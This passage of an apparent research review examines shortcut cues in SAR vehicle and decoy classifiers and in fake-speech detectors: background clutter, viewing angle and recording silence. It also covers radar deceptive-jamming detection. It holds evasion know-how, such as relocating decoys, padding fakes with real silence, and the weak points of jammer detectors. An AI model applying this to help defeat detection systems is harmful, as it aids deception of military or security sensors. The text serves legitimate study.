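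The warning led at least one group to make new images. In *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017) cited the good results some methods had achieved on MSTAR with the targets hidden. They imaged scale models of military vehicles in a laboratory, and the resulting collection has different backgrounds for training and testing.

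In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing examined a network that was 97.6 percent accurate on MSTAR. They used Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image areas that most influence a network's answer. For six of the ten vehicle types, these areas lay in the clutter. Heiligers and Huizing also used outlines of the vehicle and its shadow to blank out everything else. Shaya's summary, the source for these figures, reports 97.2 percent accuracy from the vehicle alone and 77.0 percent from the shadow alone, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In the same year, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and its accuracy exceeded 40 percent.

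In 2021, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues reported a more detailed experiment in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*. They trained a network on complete MSTAR images, then blacked out parts of the test images in every combination. The table gives the network's accuracy over all ten vehicle types and for three of them.

| Visible in the test image | All types | BTR-70 carrier | D7 bulldozer | T-72 tank |
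|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% | 98% | 15% | 94% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% | 5% | 87% | 17% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Vehicle only | 34% | 6% | 88% | 16% |
| Clutter only | 23% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Shadow only | 16% | 2% | 80% | 0% |

Removing the clutter lowered the network's accuracy almost as much as removing the vehicle did, though the effect varied widely between vehicle types. The network recognised most BTR-70s from the grass and most bulldozers from the shadow. It needed both the vehicle and the clutter to recognise T-72 tanks, and missed five out of six when the clutter was removed.

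These figures probably overstate the network's dependence on clutter. Its training images had no large black areas, so some of its errors may come from the unfamiliar input. Belloni and colleagues similarly note that blacking out the shadow changes the image least, because the shadow is already dark. A fairer test replaces the clutter with clutter from elsewhere. Geng and colleagues did this in 2023. According to Shaya, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent, which is still a large loss given that the vehicle was unchanged.

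The strange input also helps to explain why the shadow alone gave 77.0 percent in one study and 16 percent in another. Heiligers and Huizing appear to have trained their network on images that showed only the shadow, so it had to learn to recognize vehicles from shadows. Belloni and colleagues used a network that had learned from whole images and relied little on shadows, except for the bulldozer and the truck. So the shadow carries much of the information about vehicle type, but a network trained on images that also show the vehicle and the grass may hardly use it.

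Some of the clutter also comes from the vehicle. Radar waves can bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, and Belloni and colleagues note that these multipath echoes appear in the clutter and carry information about the vehicle's height and structure. A network that used the echoes would be using information about the vehicle indirectly. Masking experiments on MSTAR cannot distinguish this from a true background shortcut, because the ground never changes.

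### How much the clutter contributes

Li and colleagues wanted one figure for the contribution of each part of the image. They took the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff fairly among players who cooperate. Here the players are the vehicle (V), the shadow (S) and the clutter (C), and the payoff is the network's score for the correct vehicle type. Suppose somebody adds the three parts to an empty image one at a time. The clutter's Shapley value is the average change in the score when the clutter arrives, taken over all six possible orders:

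φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(CV) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(CS) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(CVS) − v(VS)]

For example, v(CV) is the score when only the clutter and the vehicle are visible, and v(∅) is the score for an empty image.

As an example, we can use the accuracies in the table above and set v(∅) to 10 percent, because a network given an all-black image can do no better than guess. The clutter then receives 13/3 + 31/6 + 11/6 + 65/3 = 33 points. The same calculation gives 41.5 points for the vehicle and 13.5 for the shadow. The three add up to the 88 points between guessing and the accuracy on the full image, so the clutter's share is about 38 percent.

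Li and colleagues tested eight networks trained on MSTAR, using each network's raw score instead of its accuracy and filling the missing parts with faint noise. The clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent and was larger than the vehicle's in four networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest test accuracy, 98.2 percent, and also the largest clutter share, so anyone choosing a network by test accuracy would have picked the one that depended most on clutter. In one small network, the clutter's share rose early in training, which fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that a network can learn a shortcut before the better cue.

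Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to the ratio of the vehicle's average brightness to the clutter's. Each vehicle type has a typical ratio, which is nearly the same in the training and test images. To test this explanation, they rescaled the clutter in every image so that the ratio varied randomly within the same narrow range for all types. The clutter's share then dropped, which confirms that brightness was one of the cues. The largest networks still relied on clutter. Rescaling leaves the pattern of bright and dark points intact, and they conclude that these networks had memorised that texture.

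The outlines of vehicle and shadow in this analysis come from computer models of the vehicles, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some outlines do not match the radar image. Echoes from the edge of a vehicle may therefore count as clutter.

### The same shortcut in a newer collection

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR, partly because of these flaws. Over nearly two years, their team at China's National University of Defense Technology imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle from the air, in five kinds of scene and at four depression angles. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and that the public release has about 97,000 distinct images.

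Shaya ran background-only tests on both collections by centring a square on each vehicle and setting every pixel inside it to zero. The square was always the same size, so it did not reveal the vehicle's size. Shaya masked the training and test images in the same way, so no network was tested on an unfamiliar kind of input. The main network was ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on ordinary photographs, and each figure in the table is an average over three training runs.

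| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square only | not needed | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR test that gave 73.3 percent accuracy, a square of 96 by 96 pixels covered the vehicle in each 128 by 128 image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. Part of the vehicle's shadow could in principle reach into that frame, since at a depression angle of 15 degrees a shadow on flat ground is nearly four times as long as the vehicle is high. But shrinking the square to 64 by 64 pixels, which exposed much more of the ground near the vehicle, raised accuracy only to 74.9 percent. The clues to vehicle type must therefore be spread through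 the clutter. A small network trained from scratch still reached 61.8 percent with the larger square, so the effect does not depend on a large pretrained model.

The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not centred, so the position of the blank square might reveal the type. As a control, Shaya trained a network on the position alone, and it scored 5.2 percent. Position is therefore a weak cue to the type, far weaker than the background, which yielded 63.3 percent.

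That 63.3 percent is 25 times the chance rate, even though the collection's makers set out to vary the scenes. Some of it may come from their standard test, which assigns images to training and testing at random. Shaya warns elsewhere in the paper that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. A random split puts these near-duplicates in both sets, so a network can match a test image to a training image of the same patch of ground. A stricter split would probably make the background less useful to the network.

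The networks given only the square around the vehicle did almost as well as those given the whole image, so a high score does not require the background. In ATRNet-STAR, however, the square was 80 pixels wide, while the typical box around a vehicle is 45 by 45 pixels, so about two thirds of the visible area was still shadow and soil. The MSTAR result is stronger evidence, because Heiligers and Huizing cut closely around the vehicle and still reached 97.2 percent.

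In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) trained two standard networks on MSTAR images with more or less of the surroundings visible, and found that accuracy fell steadily as the visible area grew. They conclude that the background reduces accuracy even on MSTAR's own test, and propose a training penalty to weaken its influence. But Shaya's networks and the one that Heiligers and Huizing tested were slightly more accurate with the background than without it, so whether the background slightly helps or hurts seems to depend on the network and its training.

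### When the scene changes

A high score from the background alone proves that the background can predict the vehicle's class, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. Stronger evidence comes from a second official split of ATRNet-STAR, in which the training images show vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, and the test images show them at a factory, in a town and in woodland.

Shaya's network identified 96.8 percent of vehicles in held-out images from the training scenes, but 22.8 percent in the new scenes. When Shaya hid everything outside the square in both training and testing, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent, with an increase in each of the three scenes. The background outside the square had therefore been causing errors. Liu and colleagues had suspected background interference when they published the split, and this comparison measures it.

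The background-only network also helps settle the question about multipath echoes, at least for this collection. It scored 75.6 percent on the scenes it had trained on but only 6.9 percent on new ones, barely more than can be scored from the position of the square alone. Echoes and shadows from the vehicle itself should have remained somewhat useful in a new place, so the network had mostly learned to recognize the ground.

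The background explains only part of the failure. Accuracy on whole images was 74 points lower in new scenes than in old ones, and hiding the background recovered 8 of those points. The rest of the drop could come from the ground still visible inside the square, from nearby objects that block or add echoes, or from a training set that showed most vehicle types in only one kind of scene. Shaya does not separate these causes.

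### A model pretrained on radar images

Pretraining on radar images did not make a network rely less on the background when Shaya tested SARATR-X, a foundation model. Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks, and SARATR-X was pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images. With whole images, its accuracy was almost identical to ConvNeXt-Small's, at 99.1 percent on MSTAR and 91.3 percent on the random split of ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, it was more accurate than ConvNeXt-Small, scoring 79.2 percent against 73.3 percent on MSTAR and 67.5 percent against 63.3 percent on ATRNet-STAR. This difference appeared in every training run but was not visible in the ordinary test scores.

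Shaya suggests that the pretraining method is the explanation. Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. When most patches show terrain, the network improves by learning what terrain looks like in detail, which then helps it tell one piece of ground from another. Nobody has tested this explanation. It would fit Scimeca and colleagues' finding that networks adopt the cues that are easiest for them to represent, since this kind of pretraining would make ground texture easier to represent.

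SARATR-X also did poorly when the scene changed, scoring 16.8 percent on whole images and 26.1 percent on the square around the vehicle, both below ConvNeXt-Small. That ranking is unreliable, because Liu and colleagues' own benchmark puts the two kinds of network in the opposite order, with 19.5 percent for SARATR-X and 16.5 percent for ConvNeXt.

The comparison uses only one foundation model and one training recipe. Shaya enlarged the images to fit SARATR-X and did not tune the settings of either network, so a different recipe might narrow the gap. All the tests used the strength of the echoes but not their phase or polarization, which might give a classifier better cues to the vehicle itself. Shaya also capped the ATRNet-STAR training set to save computing time, which is why ConvNeXt-Small scored 90.8 percent on whole images, while Liu and colleagues reported 96.0 percent for ConvNeXt trained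 on all the data.

### Viewing angle as a label

Shaya found that the angle of view was another accidental cue. Accuracy on ATRNet-STAR fell as the test angle got further from the nearest angle in the training set, averaging 57 percent at a gap of 15 degrees, 39 percent at 30 and 26 percent at 45. Covering more angles with the same number of images did not help.

The networks did worse on vehicle types that lacked training images at the test angle when other types had them. Shaya trained networks on images at 15 degrees and tested them at 60 degrees, where they correctly identified 22.4 percent of vehicles. When Shaya added training images at 60 degrees for 30 of the 40 types, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0 percent, and the networks assigned 89.5 percent of the images of those ten to one of the 30. They had apparently learned that a steep view meant one of the 30 types. A user would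 have had little reason to suspect this, because the networks did well on those 30 types.

The same thing could happen with decoys. Armies have many images of real vehicles from many angles and probably far fewer of enemy decoys. If a training set contains real tanks at every angle but decoys only at shallow ones, a classifier can learn to treat a steep view as evidence that a tank is real. It would then label any decoy imaged from above as real.

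### From vehicle types to decoys

MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR contain no decoys, although researchers have made artificial false targets from MSTAR images. *Investigation of the influence of camouflage on the ATR performance* (2005), a conference paper from the German Aerospace Center, describes an experiment that tested a physical decoy against a classifier trained on radar images of the real target. The decoy was designed for optical and infrared sensors, and its makers had not tried to copy the radar cues. As one would expect, it did not fool the classifier. The experiment does not show how the classifier would have handled a decoy that did copy those cues.

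The shadow result is more relevant to decoys. If shadows alone are enough to identify a vehicle among ten types with 77.0 percent accuracy, a classifier could also use them to tell tanks from poor decoys. A shadow depends on an object's outline and height and on whether the object blocks the radar beam, so a decoy with the right shape that also blocks the beam would cast nearly the right shadow. A classifier that used both shape and shadow would then lose both cues. No public measurements compare the radar shadows of decoys and real vehicles, so this is an inference from data on real vehicles.

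Decoy trials can create the same background cue because they are expensive and tend to involve few objects at few sites, as with Bergman's five Humvees at a single proving ground. If each decoy stays in its own spot while the sensor passes over it many times, the ground there becomes a shortcut cue. The same happens if all the decoys stand in one field and all the real vehicles in another. Blanking out the objects and retraining, as Shaya did, takes little extra effort. With equal numbers of real vehicles and decoys, accuracy well above 50 percent on what remains would show that a classifier can use the site to tell them apart.

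If a classifier relied on the site, an opponent could make a decoy pass as real by moving it to a different field, without redesigning it to fix its flaws.

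## Fake-speech detectors that learned the length of silence

Fake-speech detection is the closest public parallel to a decoy classifier facing redesigned decoys. A detector labels a recording as a real or artificial voice, and the methods for making artificial voices keep changing. In one widely used collection of recordings, many detectors relied on how much silence a recording contained. Several research groups then removed that silence, or added it to the fakes, and measured how many more errors the detectors made.

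Fake-speech detection is a fair comparison for decoy classification because in both tasks the fakes imitate something real, and the detector has to handle fakes from methods that were missing from its training data. Silence is a clear example of a shortcut cue, since adding a second of it to a fake voice does not make the voice more real.

The comparison with decoys has limits. Anyone can edit an audio file at almost no cost, while changing a decoy's heat pattern or radar return takes materials and money. Speech researchers also have tens of thousands of fakes for training detectors, far more than any decoy trial is likely to provide. Most of the experiments removed silence from both real and fake recordings, whereas a decoy maker can alter only the decoys.

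### Why real recordings had more silence

The recordings come from ASVspoof, a series of public contests that began in 2015. The contests are meant to protect speaker verification, which a bank might use to confirm a caller's identity by voice. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes the collection used for most of the results on silence. The real speech comes from 107 English speakers recorded in a chamber that absorbs most echoes. Some of the fakes come from text-to-speech systems, which read text aloud in a target person's voice. Others come from voice conversion, which changes a recording of one person to sound like another.

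The training set has 2,580 real recordings and 22,800 fakes made by six methods. The evaluation set has 7,355 real recordings and 63,882 fakes made by 13 methods, 11 of which do not appear in training. The organisers included the new methods to test whether detectors could recognise unfamiliar fakes.

People rarely start speaking the moment a recording begins, so real recordings usually have some silence at both ends. Most text-to-speech systems do not produce this silence. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, explain that engineers usually trim it from the training recordings because silences of arbitrary length make training harder. Voice conversion starts from a human recording and keeps most of its silence. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, measured the silence at the start of evaluation recordings and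 found a median of 0.77 seconds for real speech and 0.05 seconds for fakes.

Many text-to-speech systems leave out the silence found in real recordings, and the amount of silence in those recordings depends on how they were recorded and cut. A detector that relies on silence can therefore fail when the fakes change or when the real recordings come from a different source.

### Detection from a single number

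Müller and colleagues trained a small network to detect fake speech using only the length of the silence at the start of each recording. Its equal error rate on the evaluation set was 15.1 percent, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 85 percent.

The same network had an error rate of 31.1 percent on the development set, whose fakes come from the six training methods. It did better on the evaluation set because more of the new methods left out the silence. The shortcut therefore looked more reliable when tested on unfamiliar fakes, which is normally a good way to expose a weak detector.

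To find out whether ordinary detectors used this cue, Müller and colleagues trained three larger networks on complete recordings, and these networks had error rates of 5.9 to 8.3 percent. The researchers then trained the same networks on trimmed recordings, or on random 2.4-second slices that often missed the silence at the start. All of these versions had error rates of at least 19 percent, worse than the network that used only the length of the silence.

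Trimming also raised the error rate of RawNet2, an established detector that works directly on the sound wave, from 3.6 to 15.5 percent. Müller and colleagues trimmed the training recordings in that experiment, but whether they also trimmed the test recordings is unclear, as Elabid and Arar point out. In a more direct test, Müller and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of network that processes sound in sequence, on complete recordings and trimmed only the test recordings. This raised its error rate from 7.4 to 35.3 percent.

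### Removing silence from training, testing or both

Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, had already found a silence cue in another part of the 2019 contest, in which the attacker plays a recording of the real speaker through a loudspeaker. The fakes tended to have more silence at the end than the real recordings. The researchers noticed this because a network that used the last four seconds of each recording had an error rate of 6.0 percent, while the same design had 10.8 percent when it used the first four.

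They then removed the silence at the end in three experiments:

- When they removed it only from the test recordings, the error rate of the better network rose from 6.0 to 19.8 percent.
- When they removed it only from the training recordings, the error rate was 11.2 percent.
- When they removed it from both, the error rate was 12.9 percent.

The first and third experiments are the most informative to compare, because both used test recordings without the silence. The network trained without silence made far fewer errors than the one trained with it, so the recordings still contained useful evidence that the original network had not learned to use. But its error rate of 12.9 percent was more than twice the original 6.0 percent, so this evidence did not fully replace the silence.

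Retraining did not help every kind of detector. Two simpler statistical models had error rates of 13.3 and 15.6 percent when the silence was missing only from the test recordings. After retraining without silence, their error rates rose to 41 and 59 percent on the same test, about as bad as guessing. Chettri and colleagues suggest that, without the silence, these models could hardly tell replayed speech from real speech.

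### Neglected and absent cues

When a shortcut disappears, a detector can fail because another cue is neglected or absent. A neglected cue still separates real from fake speech, but the detector did not learn to use it. A cue is absent when the fakes match real speech in that property. Training can fix only neglect, so only neglect contributes to collapse.

Retraining a detector without the shortcut gives a rough estimate of how well it could work using the remaining cues. In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) retrained three detectors, SENet, LCNN and AASIST, after removing both the silence at the ends and the pauses within the speech. The table compares these detectors' equal error rates with those of Chettri and colleagues' network and Müller and colleagues' LSTM. The last column shows the share of the additional error that disappeared after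 retraining.

| Detector | Silence kept | Removed from test only | Removed from training and test | Recovered by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay network | 6.0% | 19.8% | 12.9% | 50% |
| LSTM | 7.4% | 35.3% | 27.3% | 29% |
| SENet | 1.1% | 25.5% | 20.1% | 22% |
| LCNN | 6.8% | 28.7% | 26.4% | 10% |
| AASIST | 1.6% | 23.8% | 21.0% | 13% |

Retraining recovered between a tenth and a half of the loss, so neglect explains some of it. In four of the five detectors, most of the loss remained. This remainder is harder to interpret because a retrained detector can still miss cues that are present.

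Results for individual methods are more revealing. The contest labels its 13 evaluation methods A07 to A19, and the next table gives AASIST's equal error rate on six of them.

| Method | Silence kept | Removed from test only | Removed from training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A09, text-to-speech for mobile devices | 0.04% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| A17, voice conversion | 1.7% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| A16, joined pieces of real speech | 1.0% | 12.4% | 4.8% |
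| A13, text-to-speech followed by conversion | 0.1% | 13.9% | 6.6% |
| A11, Tacotron 2 with a simple final step | 0.5% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| A10, Tacotron 2 with a neural final step | 1.2% | 51.3% | 45.6% |

AASIST detected A09 almost as well without silence, so it must already have been using other flaws in these fakes. For A17, retraining removed nearly all the additional error, which suggests that the detector had not been using other flaws that were available. Retraining also removed more than half of the additional error for A16 and A13. For A10, the detector performed close to chance both before and after retraining.

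A10 is the best candidate for a fake with few other detectable flaws. It uses Tacotron 2, a neural text-to-speech system, and a second network that produces the final sound wave. Wang and colleagues asked 1,145 people to imagine working in a bank's call centre and to judge whether voices were human and whether two recordings came from the same person. Listeners found A10's fakes as similar to the target speakers as real recordings were, and the difference between the fakes and real recordings in how human they sounded was only marginally significant. This result makes it less likely that the detectors were overlooking an obvious flaw, although software can detect flaws that people cannot hear.

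A11 differs from A10 only in the final step, which turns a computed spectrum into sound. In the 2019 contest, two simple baseline detectors had error rates of about 0.1 percent on A11, but 15 and 19 percent on A10. A10 and A11 both leave out the silence at the ends, so silence cannot easily explain this difference, and A11's final step probably leaves traces in the sound. Yet all three of Zhang and colleagues' retrained detectors had error rates above 33 percent on A11. Some of that error is probably due to the detectors still neglecting these traces after retraining.

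The available fakes also limited what retraining could achieve. The retrained AASIST had an error rate of 1.3 percent on the development set, which contains only methods seen in training, and 21.0 percent on the evaluation set. The familiar fakes had plenty of flaws besides missing silence, but learning them did not prepare the detector for the flaws of new methods. Even A10 might be detectable by a network trained on A10 fakes, which these experiments did not try. Errors that remain after retraining on old fakes are therefore weak evidence that the new ones are flawless, and the same is true when a decoy classifier is retrained only on old decoys.

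### Adding real silence to fakes

When researchers remove silence from every test recording, a detector that relies on silence becomes more likely to classify real voices as fake. A decoy maker instead tries to make fakes pass as real. Zhang and colleagues also tested this by attaching silence from real training recordings to both ends of each fake, while leaving the real recordings unchanged.

SENet's equal error rate rose from 1.1 to 23.1 percent, LCNN's from 6.8 to 25.4 percent and AASIST's from 1.6 to 15.9 percent. The effect again depended on the fake's other flaws. AASIST's error rate rose from 1.2 to 36.4 percent on A10, but only from 0.04 to 0.55 percent on A09. On a harder collection from the 2021 contest, SENet's error rate reached 72.7 percent. A rate above 50 percent means the detector tended to rate fakes as more real than real recordings.

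Attaching faint white noise instead of real silence also worked, though less well. Zhang and colleagues measured error rates of 2.9 percent for SENet, 9.3 percent for LCNN and 12.6 percent for AASIST. The detectors evidently responded to the content of the silence as well as its length. Silence in a real recording includes breathing and background noise, which many synthesis methods reproduce badly.

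To examine the content of silence separately, Zhang and colleagues replaced all the speech in each recording with zeros and kept the silence. SENet had an error rate of only 6.2 percent when trained and tested on these recordings. This test resembles the background-only tests on radar images. When the researchers instead replaced the silence with zeros and kept its length, AASIST's error rate rose from 1.6 to 2.5 percent, mainly because it became worse at detecting voice conversion. Converted voices have about as much silence as real ones, so a detector has to use other evidence, such as the content of that silence.

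### A hidden test in the 2021 contest

The organisers of the next contest checked whether the competing detectors relied on silence. As *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) explains, they used software to remove the parts without speech from a random selection of recordings, and mixed these into the test data without telling the teams. The ten best detectors did much worse on these recordings, especially when the fakes came from text-to-speech. The hidden recordings did not count towards the rankings, so a team could still rank well with a detector that depended on silence.

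The contest also showed that the best detector in one task had difficulty mainly with recognising unfamiliar real voices. The task included real recordings from two other collections, and the detector's equal error rate was 15.6 percent overall. When the organisers kept all the fakes but counted only real recordings from the 2019 collection, the rate was 0.55 percent. With real recordings from a 2018 collection instead, it was 23.4 percent.

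Silence may be part of the reason. The share of silence in a recording alone separated real 2019 recordings from real 2018 recordings with an error rate of 11.9 percent. The organisers suspect that the detectors had learned to treat the amount of silence in the 2019 recordings as a sign of a real voice. Similarly, if all the real tanks in its training data had warm engines, a decoy classifier could label real tanks with cold engines as decoys.

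The organisers argue that detectors should not use the length of silence, because it depends on how the dataset was assembled. They think what the silence contains may be legitimate evidence, since natural recordings include background noise and breathing. But an attacker can cut the silence out, so even this cue may be unreliable.

*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the parts of recordings without speech are still the dominant shortcut in standard collections, and that combining collections does not remove the dependence on them. Trimming those parts from the training recordings removed this dependence but made overall performance considerably worse.

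### Silence in a pretrained speech model

Elabid and Arar tested whether the shortcut also affects detectors built on a large pretrained speech model, WavLM Base, which had learned general features of speech from 960 hours of recordings. They kept its 12 layers fixed and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer, with and without the silence at the ends of the recordings.

For layer 4, in one of their two set-ups, the equal error rates were:

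| Training recordings | Complete test recordings | Trimmed test recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| Trimmed | 5.4% | 6.0% |

The classifier trained on complete recordings depended heavily on silence, while the one trained on trimmed recordings did almost equally well with or without it. Trimming only the test recordings raised the error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. Retraining removed 28 percent of that added error, which is within the range of the earlier studies.

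Elabid and Arar could predict the length of the silence at the start about equally well from every layer, so discarding one layer would not remove the cue, but its effect varied by layer. With the silence present, layer 1 had an error rate of 3.2 percent and ranked sixth of the 12 layers. Trimming the silence raised its error rate to 16.0 percent and moved it to last place.

A10 was again the method most affected. In the six configurations that Elabid and Arar examined, trimming both the training and test recordings raised its error rate from about 3–4.5 percent to 20–29 percent. The error rate for A13 rose by at most 0.12 points. AASIST had been much worse at detecting A13 without silence, even after retraining, so the recordings must have contained evidence that AASIST missed or that Zhang and colleagues' more thorough removal of silence destroyed.

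These figures may understate the detectors' dependence on silence, because the trimming was incomplete. A classifier that used only the remaining silence still had an error rate of 32 to 36 percent, clearly better than guessing. Stricter trimming made A10 even harder to detect, but it may also have removed quiet speech.

Elabid and Arar also tested the classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. The cue was reversed there, with a median of 0.24 seconds of opening silence in fakes and none in real recordings. Trimming the training and test recordings lowered the error rate for most layers. For layer 5, it fell by 3.9 points to 16.5 percent, although the same change had raised that layer's error rate on the ASVspoof recordings from 1.4 to 5.0 percent.

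## A network that detects false targets in radar images

The speech detectors came to rely on silence by accident, but Pu, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose their cue in advance. In *A Scattering Feature-Enhanced Network for SAR Deceptive Jamming Discrimination*, they identified what a radar jammer cannot easily imitate and designed the first layer of their decoy classifier to bring it out.

The decoys in this study are radar signals rather than physical objects. A jammer receives the pulses of a SAR system, alters them to match a stored template of a vehicle and sends them back, so the radar image shows a vehicle where there is none. Pu and colleagues simulated all the false vehicles, but they based many of them on real radar images of military vehicles.

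### Echoes tied to the jammer's position

A SAR beam sweeps across the ground as the aircraft flies past. Each point on a real vehicle returns echoes only while the beam is on it, so echoes from points further along the flight direction start and stop slightly later. The timing of the echoes therefore varies continuously across the vehicle.

A single fixed jammer can respond effectively only while the radar beam is on it. It can imitate echoes from many points at once, but these false echoes all start and stop together, at times that depend on the jammer's position.

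The radar's processing still puts the false points in the right places and in focus, so the vehicle looks convincing. But an error remains in the phase, the position of a wave within its cycle. According to Pu and colleagues' analysis, this error grows with the distance between the false point and the jammer along the flight direction, and disappears where the two coincide.

The cue would not reveal an inflatable or metal decoy, because an object on the ground returns its own echoes.

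### How the first layer works

The filters in the network's first layer follow a formula for how strongly a straight reflecting edge, such as the side of a hull, returns radar waves at different angles and frequencies. The formula has two unknowns, the length of the edge and the direction it faces. The layer has five filters of 5 by 5 pixels, which start with lengths between 0.4 and 1.6 times a typical value of half a metre to a metre. Training then adjusts the lengths and the direction, whereas in most image networks it can set every number in the first layer's filters.

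The layer combines the outputs of the five filters, strengthens the edges in the image and passes the result to the main network. In a false vehicle, the phase errors should disturb how neighbouring echoes combine and so make its edges look slightly different from a real vehicle's. The filters are meant to enlarge this difference.

The link between the filters and the cue is indirect, because the network receives a single-channel image, which presumably records brightness but not phase. A phase error does not change the brightness of an isolated point, so the error can be visible only where the echoes of neighbouring points overlap. An experiment would be needed to determine whether enough of the cue survives in such an image.

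### Accuracy with and without the layer

Pu and colleagues had no measured images of false targets, so they simulated 1,798 images, some of real targets and some of false ones. They started with images from MSTAR and images computed from scale models of tanks and cars. They reconstructed the radar echoes from these images, then simulated what the radar would record with and without a jammer. Both sources supplied real targets and templates for false ones.

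The training set has 1,400 images, 722 of them with false targets. The test set has 398 images, 215 of them with false targets, so a classifier that labeled every image "false" would be right 54 percent of the time. Both sets include false targets generated by four published methods, in similar proportions. The test set includes some vehicle types and viewing angles that are missing from the training set.

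The researchers tested each network at seven noise levels. At 5 decibels (dB) the signal is about three times as strong as the noise, and at −15 dB the noise is about 30 times as strong as the signal. The table gives the accuracy of the main network and of ResNet-50, with and without the special first layer.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with the layer | Main network | Main network with the layer |
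|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dB | 94.2% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| −3 dB | 90.2% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 96.2% |
| −9 dB | 77.9% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 95.2% |
| −15 dB | 68.8% | 82.2% | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| Average of all seven levels | 82.9% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

The complete network averaged 94.97 percent, while eight existing networks averaged between 81.7 and 88.9 percent. Adding the layer to those networks raised their averages by 4.8 to 9.8 points. The complete network has about 4 million adjustable parameters, compared with 23.5 million for ResNet-50.

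The layer clearly helps, but these results do not establish why. The main network already averaged 89.95 percent without it, so a network without the cue built in could already detect most of the difference between real and false targets. The layer added five percentage points, or about 20 of the 398 test images. A general-purpose edge filter might also have helped, especially in heavy noise, but Pu and colleagues did not compare their layer with one of the same size.

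The researchers report only overall accuracy, so the decoy detection rate is uncertain. An accuracy of 94.97 percent on 398 images means about 20 errors. If all of them were missed decoys, the network detected 91 percent of the false targets. If all of them were false alarms, it detected every false target but labelled 11 percent of the real ones as false. The researchers also call these images a validation set in one place and a test set in another. If they used them to choose the network's settings, the score is somewhat inflated.

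### Did the network use the intended cue?

The length of flight path needed for one image is about the wavelength times the range, divided by twice the resolution. With the published radar settings, this is roughly 230 to 390 metres, depending on which of the two stated resolutions applies. The jammer was never more than 30 metres along the flight direction from the centre of the scene, where the vehicle appeared. This is at most 8 to 13 percent of the path's length, so the jammer's echoes always covered most of the correct stretch.

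Liu, Zhao and Huang (2019), in *Anti-deceptive Jamming Methods Based on Single-channel Synthetic Aperture Radar*, tested the same physical difference without a neural network. They formed two images from the same data, using a filter for the second that kept the real echoes whole but cut off part of the false ones. This made false objects dimmer and more blurred in the second image, so subtracting one image from the other left mainly the false objects. In a simulated scene, the method exposed most of the false vehicles, buildings and fields. It missed false vehicles and some false buildings whose distance from the jammer was less than 5 percent of the length of the flight path.

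If Pu and colleagues spread their jammers evenly over the 30 metres on either side, roughly 40 to 65 percent of their false vehicles were within that limit. The two methods work differently, so the limit may not apply here. Still, the network must either be much more sensitive to the mismatch or also use other evidence.

The software that generated the false targets could be a source of other evidence. Each of the four methods simplifies the calculation differently and may leave its own traces in the image. All four appear in training, so the network could have learned these traces. If the simulation treated the ground around the vehicles differently in real and false images, the network could also have used the ground, as networks do when sorting MSTAR vehicles by type.

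A simple check would be to sort the existing test results by the jammer's distance from the false vehicle. If the network relies on the intended cue, it should detect false vehicles more often when the jammer is farther away.

### Cues set by physics and cues set by workmanship

Workmanship cues come from limits in the decoy maker's skill or equipment. For example, a more careful manufacturer can remove a visible seam from an inflatable tank without changing the basic design. Physical cues come from the way a decoy produces its signal. They remain however well the decoy is made, so removing them requires a different design.

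Many defences against radar jammers rely on flaws in how the jammer is built. *Deceptive Jamming Detection in Radar Systems Leveraging Quantization-Induced Features* (2026) presents detectors that look for the distortion left by a jammer's simple, low-resolution electronics. In simulations, one of them detected 92.37 percent of false-target blocks in the image when the jammer was stationary and 100 percent when it was moving. A jammer with higher-resolution electronics would leave less distortion to detect.

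Another common defence varies the radar's pulses, on the assumption that a jammer cannot analyse and answer one pulse before the next arrives. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Suppression of Deceptive Jamming in SAR Using Amplitude-Dithered Signals*, warn that better jammers are undermining this assumption. Liu, Zhao and Huang expect such defences to lead to a cycle of upgrades on both sides. They argue that their own method will not fail as jammers improve, because it uses a difference in how real and false echoes form.

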